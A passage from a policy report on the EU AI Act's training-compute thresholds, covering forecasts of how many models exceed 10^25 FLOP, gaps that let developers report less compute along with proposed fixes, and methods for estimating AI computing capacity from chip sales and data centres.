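They defend compute only as an initial filter that triggers notification and further testing. Such a filter may catch some harmless models without doing much damage, because closer examination will show that they are harmless.

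### The case against, and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, further training after the main run, and more computation per answer can each make a small model outperform a larger one. She therefore considered fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to miss real risks.

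One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it less than a year later with only 8 billion. The models differ much less in compute than in size, because Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion. The architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model had about a twentieth of the parameters and used about a fifth of the compute.

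Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker oversimplifies what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. The European rule fits their description fairly well, since a provider can contest the presumption and most of the duties are to investigate and report. Heim and Koessler also regard better algorithms as gradual progress that regulators can account for by updating the threshold, rather than as a way to evade it.

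Their defence works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. Further scrutiny can clear a large model that turns out to be weak, but a small, capable model won't get that scrutiny unless the regulator has another way to find it. The Commission's power to designate models answers Hooker's objection only to the extent that the Commission uses it.

*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, objects that the compute thresholds are one-dimensional and depart significantly from the AI Act's technology-neutral approach. The original Act classified systems by what people used them for, whatever the technology, and legislators added the thresholds after ChatGPT appeared. A rule based on training compute does depend on how developers currently build models, and it will need revision if they change their methods.

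### How many models will pass 10^25

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if the regulator can examine the models that exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold up to the end of 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI and worked out how developers might divide it among models.

Kumar and Manning combined two estimates of how fast total compute grows. A forecast of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 gave 6.3-fold. They weighted the forecast three times as heavily, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, and got a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference,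 experiments and other uses.

Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model in the data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90 per cent of all training compute. They found a similar pattern in earlier years and assumed that it would continue. They also assumed that the largest model would use between 5 and 50 per cent of a year's training compute. At most two models of that size could be trained in a year if each used 50 per cent of the total, and at most twenty if each used 5 per cent.

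For each size range, the simulation then drew models at random until they had used up the compute available. Repeating the process 1,000 times gave the following medians and 90 per cent intervals:

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
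| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These counts are cumulative, so a model released in 2023 is still in the total for 2028. The medians imply that the number added each year also rises, from about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90 per cent interval. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but the method's settings came largely from the same years, which weakens the test. The end of 2024 is a somewhat better test because they left that year's data out when fitting the trends. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had counted 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its estimated value.

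The number of models the EU will have to supervise may also differ from the forecast. It could be lower because some models will be available only in China and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. It could be higher because Epoch AI's database leaves out little-known or little-used models, and companies that modify existing models may acquire duties too. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026. The lowest bound of their intervals was 25 and the highest was 2,007, which shows how much such forecasts depend on the method.

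### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A threshold can instead depend on the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would look at the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A new record of 2 × 10^27 would raise it to 2 × 10^26.

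With this rule, which covers models trained with at least a tenth of the record compute, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays stable because the threshold rises as developers train larger models. A cutoff of about a third of the record would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and one of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The 90 per cent intervals are still wide, running from 7 to 35 models in 2028 for the one-tenth cutoff.

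A stable workload would help an agency with a fixed number of staff, but developers would find the rule harder to plan around. A company might start a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had meanwhile trained something much larger. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories could influence the threshold through what they disclose. Announcing an enormous run would raise the threshold for everybody, and concealing one would keep it low. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, which outsiders can often only estimate.

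Whether a threshold should rise with the largest training run to date depends on which danger it is meant to address. If the main concern is capabilities that nobody has seen before, a regulator should watch the developers training the largest models. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous after larger models appear. A rising threshold would stop covering new models of that size just as more developers became able to train them.

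### Why the same total means more each year

Developers keep improving their algorithms, so the same performance takes fewer operations over time. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated, from 231 language models, that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from three years earlier takes about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Across the interval, the figure ranges from 6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, so the newer model falls well below the European threshold even at the slowest rate in that range.

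In the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues questioned how widely this estimate applies. They tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by training small models with and without the main innovations. Their experiments and a survey of other work explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size. The researchers concluded that efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models than the headline estimate suggests.

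Both results show that efficiency has improved a great deal for the largest models. They differ on how soon a developer with few chips can catch up, which is the key question for a threshold that exempts small developers. Erben and colleagues point out that repeating such experiments at the scale of the largest models would be prohibitively expensive. Regulators are therefore unlikely to get a precise figure.

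Researchers established the scaling laws mainly for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can produce large gains in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The EU counts the compute for both in one cumulative total, although one operation of reinforcement learning may improve a model more, or less, than one operation of pre-training.

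OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could get more improvement from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again as developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

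For a law, which of the two models used more compute matters less than whether each exceeds the threshold. Both probably exceeded 10^25, in which case the European rule covers them equally. A threshold of 10^26 could have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its stronger successor. Erben and colleagues warned that developers might keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them afterwards with little additional compute, which would make compute thresholds ineffective. They saw no sign of this in their data. GPT-5 is at least a partial sign, though one pair of models from one company doesn't establish a trend, and outsiders have only estimates of the compute each model used.

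The training total also leaves out inference, the computation a model does when it answers, such as working through a problem in many steps or producing a hundred attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it uses extra computation for each answer. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but it is well established that extra computation at inference can reduce the training needed for a given capability.

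Saving on training in this way requires additional inference every time the model is used, so serving millions of users becomes expensive. The expense is a weaker obstacle for an attacker who needs to solve one difficult problem and can spend a lot on it. *Beyond Training* also points to software that lets a model use tools, store notes and work on a task for hours. Such software can make the same model far more capable in one company's product than in another's, so no figure that its developer calculates before release can fully describe its capabilities.

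### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Growing training runs are a reason to raise a fixed compute threshold, while improving algorithms are a reason to lower it. Leading developers use four to five times as much compute each year, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP reach capabilities that once required more. Experts who agree about both trends can still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

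The AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is a reason to raise the 10^25 threshold. A model has such capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and those keep improving. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 in a study that the Commission published without adopting its conclusions. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number they think a regulator could examine properly. They think 10^25 also catches older models that are unlikely to pose systemic risks.

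At the current rate of growth, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of larger training runs. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, which fits the target of 10 to 20, but about 34 in 2028. Erben and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also suggest that the regulator publish the range it expects for later thresholds, because a training run typically takes two to six months and developers need to plan further ahead than the next review.

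MLex reported that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold for another reason, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supports revising the threshold, combined with a mechanism for rebuttal, so support for a revision doesn't show that someone thinks the risks are small.

The argument for lowering the threshold is that if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 deserved scrutiny because of what it could do, so does a model with the same abilities that took 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. But a threshold that low would cover a very large number of models. By about July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Many were obsolete. Erben and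 colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and would deal with capable small models mainly through other rules.

The same capability can also become less dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is a serious threat while only attackers have it, but less of one once defenders have used similar models to fix their systems. Heim and Koessler say this kind of adaptation is a reason to raise the threshold, as is evidence that models above it pose little risk. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions could cope with an attack. Regulators can't answer these questions by measuring compute more accurately, and the answers may differ for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

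Regulators could use several thresholds instead of choosing a single higher or lower one. The European Commission has said it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. It could keep 10^25 for notification and reserve the most expensive evaluations for models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models, and with capability tests, to catch the most capable ones. A user count would still miss a powerful small model that few people had started to use, and a capability test would find it only if somebody had a reason to run one.

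## How training-compute figures can be kept below a threshold

A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by using less compute, or by using compute that the rules let it leave out or underestimate. Only using less compute is likely to make the model weaker. The European Commission's guidelines describe what counts towards the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in enough detail to work out how large each gap in the rules is, what a developer gives up by using it, and how the Commission could close it.

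### The error margin and the choice of method

Under the Commission's 30 per cent error margin, a reported 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with a true total of 10^25, and a report just under 10^25 is consistent with a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25. A developer could therefore leave out up to 23 per cent of the compute it used, at no cost. Deliberately reporting the lowest figure in the range would breach the duty to give a best judgement, but an outsider would find that hard to prove.

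A developer whose compute estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to send it to anyone, though the European Commission expects the developer to keep monitoring its compute. The Commission can request a model's technical documentation, but developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to keep that documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. That classification can depend on the compute estimate, so a low estimate can exempt these developers from keeping the documents that would help to check it.

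The Commission could close this gap by requiring notification whenever the top of a developer's error range reaches 10^25. With a 30 per cent margin, the duty would begin at an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24. A developer that could show its estimate was accurate to within 10 per cent wouldn't have to notify until 9.1 × 10^24, which would give it a reason to measure carefully. Developers would have to notify the Commission of some models that were actually below the threshold, but for those the Commission could require only the estimate and a description of how the developer made it.

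Utilisation gives a developer more room than the margin does. Suppose it runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At their 16-bit peak speed they would perform 2.56 × 10^25 operations, and the total depends on what share of that speed the developer enters:

| Utilisation entered | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 30 per cent | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 39 per cent | 1.0 × 10^25 |
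| 50 per cent | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 × 10^25 |

All these values are within the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models. The Commission lets developers use either achieved or expected utilisation. A developer can plausibly defend a low expectation before training, but the Commission could require a new estimate based on measured utilisation when the run ends. This would take little work if averages for the whole cluster were enough. Erben and colleagues consider logs for each chip unwieldy, partly because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

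A developer can also calculate its training compute both from the hardware and from the model's architecture, then use the lower result. If the two results differed by the average factor of 1.4, they could be 1.19 × 10^25 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the higher one would exceed the 10^25 notification threshold. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and use their geometric mean, which in this case is 1.01 × 10^25.

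Erben and colleagues' proposal also has a gap, because it would exempt operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total from detailed tracking. If a developer could leave those operations out of its total, a model that used almost 1.25 × 10^25 operations would fall below the 10^25 threshold. They would let the regulator demand that any particular technique be counted, and they consider an error of that size tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That tolerance is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10^25, but it doesn't help with one close to the threshold.

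### Computation that the rules leave out

The exclusions can remove much more than the error margin. Take an invented developer that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula, training uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 5 trillion are private synthetic text that the developer generated with a 400-billion-parameter model. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token:

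2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The cumulative total is 1.03 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, however, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate it, and the total for the same model falls to 6.3 × 10^24.

Publishing the text removes 39 per cent of the total. At about four bytes per token, 5 trillion tokens take up roughly 20 terabytes, which is cheap to host. The larger drawback is that competitors could train on the text too, but a developer that already planned to release its data gives up nothing extra to get the exclusion.

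The Commission's treatment of discarded samples is also unclear. If a developer publishes only the samples it trained on, it could argue that all its training data are public and that none of the compute used to generate samples counts. The Commission could reply that the rejected samples also contributed to the model's capabilities.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that finds the text online, but not for one that generated it. The Commission could therefore require developers to count all synthetic data they generated or commissioned, even if they published it. Two companies could still publish data for each other's benefit, so the rule would also have to cover such arrangements.

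Distillation can keep more compute out of the figure, because the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, describes a company that trains a parent model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never offers it in the EU. The company then uses the parent to train a smaller model, which it sells there. The smaller model may be nearly as capable, although its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

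A company may not be able to escape its duties by distilling its own model. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation when explaining why it defines a model so broadly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller variants count as general-purpose models if the larger ones did. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, the distilled model would carry the same duties as its parent. But then the explicit exclusion of the parent's compute would make little difference when one company owns both models. The Commission could settle the question by presuming that a distilled model has its parent's classification unless the developer shows that it is less capable.

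Companies have commercial reasons to make small models, including that they are cheaper to run, so distillation adds little to what a developer would spend anyway. A distilled model below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the law.

Developers can also combine models without merging their parameters. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models work on each other's answers. The combination did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of response quality. If six models were each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, their combined training compute would be 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but none would exceed 10^25 individually. The Commission adds up compute when a developer merges parameters, but its list doesn't mention models that stay separate. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the compute of separate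 models, because they think such combinations rarely produce abilities that none of the individual models has.

If that proves wrong, regulators could assess a set of general-purpose models as a whole when one company designed them to work together. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems take this approach to systems split into several parts, to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A similar rule for general-purpose models would need to exclude ordinary products that happen to use several models, or it would cover thousands of harmless ones.

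### Modified models and the one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects the rule to matter mainly in the future, since few modifications are now that large.

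For the largest models, a third of the original training compute is a lot. A company could use just under 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, without acquiring any duties under this test. The test is only indicative. In principle, the duties depend on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a well-chosen modification could do that with far less compute.

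If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The compute that Thomson Reuters used to adapt Alibaba's Qwen model was well under a third of the original's estimated compute, but about 14 times the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original's compute therefore has a reason to estimate it, and to make the estimate high. The Commission could discourage inflated estimates by requiring modifiers to use the lowest figure consistent with what the original developer has published.

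A model can also pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company then adds 2.9 × 10^24. The cumulative total is 1.19 × 10^25, because it includes the training of existing parameters. But the first company's training stayed below 10^25, and the second company doesn't become a provider under the indicative test because it used less than a third of the original model's compute.

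Repeated modifications make the problem larger. In its section on modified models, the Commission doesn't explain how to treat a series of small changes by different companies, or whether "the original model" means the first model or the one each company received. Eight rounds of changes, each just under the one-third limit, would multiply the total compute almost tenfold if the limit is based on the model each company received, but by at most 3.7 if it is based on the first model. It is also unclear whether one company could stay below the limit by splitting a 40 per cent modification into two of 20 per cent.

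Such a chain would be expensive to organise, and each company would need access to the previous one's parameters. It is most plausible with openly released models, which companies already modify one after another for ordinary reasons. The Commission could add up the compute used in all modifications since the original training run and require whichever company takes the total past 10^25 FLOP to notify it. A company making a small change at the end of a long chain might then face heavy duties, so the rule would need an exemption for very small changes.

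The original developer can't divide its own work in this way, because the Commission treats its later changes as part of the same model. However, this creates a temporary gap. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the extension covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A developer could therefore keep improving an old model under the later deadline, while a competitor that started a new training run would have to comply at once. Until August 2027, the Commission could end the extension for any model whose developer has added more than a third to its original compute.

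### Dividing the work among companies or sites

Dividing training among contractors or consortium members doesn't reduce the total under EU rules, because compute is counted for each model. If three consortium members each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The exception is compute that an independent company uses to modify the model, if it is less than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

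A company can, however, move the duty to someone else. If a non-EU developer clearly prohibits distribution and use of its model in the EU, but a customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. The compute still counts, but the duty falls on a company that may know little about how the model was trained. The developer gives up authorised sales in the EU, which is a large loss for a big company but a small one for a company with few European customers. The Commission could limit this practice by refusing to accept an exclusion when the developer knows the customer is selling in the EU.

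Dividing the work among sites doesn't reduce a total in FLOP either, but it can take the training outside a rule that covers only single clusters. Harned notes that one provision of the revoked US executive order applied its 10^26 threshold only to training in a single large data centre. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used similar figures without requiring a single site. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that training across many small sites is feasible, at extra cost. A legislator who wants to cover a model wherever its developer trained it should therefore count the operations for the whole model, as the EU does.

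### Evidence that developers have used these gaps

Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips are documented cases of a company designing around an export limit, but no comparable case is established for training-compute thresholds. Harned and Rahman describe what developers could do, and neither set out to find developers who had kept their compute totals down for legal reasons.

The most useful evidence has not been checked: whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, whether providers have disputed their classification, and whether companies have said publicly that a threshold influenced a training run. The lack of an established case is therefore not a sign that developers haven't exploited the gaps.

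Bunching just below the threshold would also be hard to detect. The interval from 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 spans a factor of 1.3, less than the average difference between the two methods of estimating compute, so errors in outside estimates could scatter a real cluster across both sides of the threshold. According to the counts in The Stack, Epoch AI couldn't confidently place almost two-fifths of the candidates above or below 10^23.

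A convincing study would use totals that developers had calculated themselves, compare the number of models just below 10^25 FLOP with the numbers around values that have no legal meaning, and check whether an excess appeared only after legislators had agreed on the threshold. It would still have to rule out the possibility that developers had trained smaller models.

Official disputes have had little time to emerge. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later that month the Commission asked companies for information about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including some Chinese ones, according to Arab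 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request for information doesn't show that a company broke a rule or misreported its compute.

### Lost capability and the power to designate

A developer that trains with less compute usually gives up some capability. How much this deters the developer depends on how far the run would otherwise exceed the threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, reducing a run from 1.3 × 10^25 to 10^25 sets the developer back about three months in algorithmic progress. Reducing it from 5 × 10^25 sets the developer back about a year and a half. A leading laboratory would be unlikely to accept the longer delay to avoid safety evaluations, but a smaller company might accept three months.

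A developer can report less compute than it uses, without sacrificing any capability, by entering a low utilisation figure or publishing synthetic data. Distillation also lowers the reported figure and may sacrifice little capability. Amendments to the counting rules should address these gaps before they address developers that stop training early, because the capability lost by stopping early is already a deterrent.

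The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48. This power makes every gap less useful, because a developer that brings its total down to 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still face the full set of duties.

Keeping the total legitimately below the threshold also delays the provider's duties, which then begin only when the Commission tells the provider that it has designated the model. If the Commission takes nine months to find and assess the model, the provider avoids nine months of duties without breaking the law. A provider that should have notified the Commission and didn't is subject to the duties from the moment its model met the threshold, and it may be fined.

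In principle, a model with capabilities equal to the most advanced ones falls under the systemic-risk rules whatever its compute. But the Commission has yet to specify the tests that would identify such capabilities, and until it does, a developer that trains its own model has to notify the Commission only if the model reaches the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) summarised an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. According to the note, reviewing the compute threshold was a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority, though it was unclear whether the Commission would postpone them beyond 2026. Even with a better threshold, the Commission would need the criteria to deal consistently with capable models that fall below it.

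## Estimating how much compute a company or country has

A training total measures the compute used to train one finished model. A company or country's capacity to train more such models and serve users depends on the chips it controls, which no public register lists. Researchers therefore estimate computing power from chip makers' sales or from data centres they can observe from outside. Governments can also require owners to report their computing power, but the mandatory reports that exist so far mostly cover electricity.

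### Starting from chip sales

The simplest version of the sales method divides a chip maker's revenue by the price of its chips. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If all of them had been MI300Xs, its flagship that year, $5 billion would mean 500,000 chips at $10,000 each or about 333,000 at $15,000. Both prices are within the range used for Epoch AI's estimates, which comes from press and analysts' reports (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). AMD usually reports AI chips together with ordinary server processors, so in most quarters the AI chip revenue is uncertain too. For the second quarter of 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the paper cited above, estimates that AI chips made up between 25 and 40 per cent of the combined $3.24 billion.

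Amazon designs AI chips mainly for its own data centres, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate how many it has. You et al. started with the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses that Amazon had equipped for the AI company Anthropic. They judged that these were about half of all Trainium2s in use, which gave a total of about 2.5 million. If the true share were a third, the total would be 3.9 million. Because the total is extrapolated from two sites, it can't serve as an independent check on site-based estimates.

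For Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, You and colleagues relied on other analysts' estimates, which disagreed. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 production at about 800,000 chips and the broker Bernstein put it at 700,000, but the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. They suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Officials defending export controls also had a reason to prefer a low number, and companies that want to sell to China have a reason to prefer a high one.

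Epoch AI converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the total had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If that pace continued, the total would have been about 45 million by the start of December 2026.

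Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals for its estimates, most of which span a factor of about two. It covers five large chip designers and leaves out smaller ones. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which matters little while the stock grows so fast. It counts chips when they are delivered, often to a server maker, and they may take months to start running in a data centre.

Dividing the total among companies requires further estimates. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each one's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership fills in the shares from analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 per cent and Meta about 11 per cent in 2024. Meta's plans allow a rough check on its share. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation)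 that year, which would have been 12.5 per cent of estimated sales, but it never confirmed that it bought them.

Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, appear to own very few. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates use separately, from spending, power and company statements. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the world stock at the time.

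### Starting from a building and its power

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how its staff identify cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. From that they work out the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and then the number of chips:

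IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of the server and network

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and used them to estimate a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size, because staff had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Permits for backup generators and statements by builders help to narrow the range. The method is harder to apply to some Amazon buildings, which hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious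 cooling fans outside.

Estimating computing power from electrical power introduces a larger error. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It ran 200,000 H100 and H200 chips on about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. xAI then built Colossus 2 nearby, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated its IT power at 946 MW in August 2026. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would power about 630,000 chips, or 630,000 H100-equivalents, since an H100 and an H200 each count as one.

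The calculation mixes 300 MW for the whole facility, including cooling, with 946 MW for computing equipment alone (IT power). When it has no better information, Epoch AI assumes that a site like this needs 1.4 times its IT power in total. On that assumption, each Colossus chip used about 1.07 kW of IT power, and 946 MW would supply about 880,000 such chips. The original site's chip count is uncertain too, because OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that the 300 MW also supplied about 30,000 newer chips.

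Colossus 2 doesn't contain H100s, however. The prospectus that SpaceX had to publish before selling shares to the public listed 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on about 210 MW, 110,000 GB300s on 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s on over 400 MW. Epoch AI concluded from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the expansion was finished by June 2026. That makes 440,000 chips on 830 MW, and adding 14 per cent for other computing equipment gives the 946 MW. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

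| Chips assumed at a site with 946 MW of IT power | IT power per chip (kW) | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, using Colossus's 1.5 kW unadjusted | 1.5 | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| H100s, after removing cooling and other overheads | 1.07 | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| GB200s and GB300s, as in the prospectus | 2.15 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 |

The unadjusted calculation gives 43 per cent too many chips and 43 per cent too little computing power. An analyst who knows a data centre's power but not its chip type could make a bigger mistake in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre has 18 per cent of the power that Colossus 2 had in August but 7 per cent of the computing power, because its Ascend chips do less computation with the same electricity. At Horinger's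 ratio of computing power to electricity, Colossus 2's 946 MW would supply about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

The conversion from power to computing power also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for a single site has been doubling every ten months in power but every seven months in computing power. At those rates, computing power per megawatt at the leading site rises by about 40 per cent a year, and a two-year-old conversion factor would underestimate the site's computing power by about half.

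Late in 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are capacities, and the average data centre draws only 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity. Most of the sites are in the United States, and small ones are harder to find. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. A world total extrapolated from these sites could therefore vary by a factor of 2.6 across that interval.

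A year earlier, the database contained 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Much of its growth since then comes from finding more data centres, so comparing its totals over time would exaggerate how fast companies were building.

### A dataset of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how the largest machines have changed. It examines individual sites, but uses published descriptions instead of satellite images. It covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, drawn from company announcements, the TOP500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI and, when it began operating, have at least 1 per cent of the leading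 system's performance.

To measure growth, they took the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating:

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance (16-bit) | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Power needed | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |

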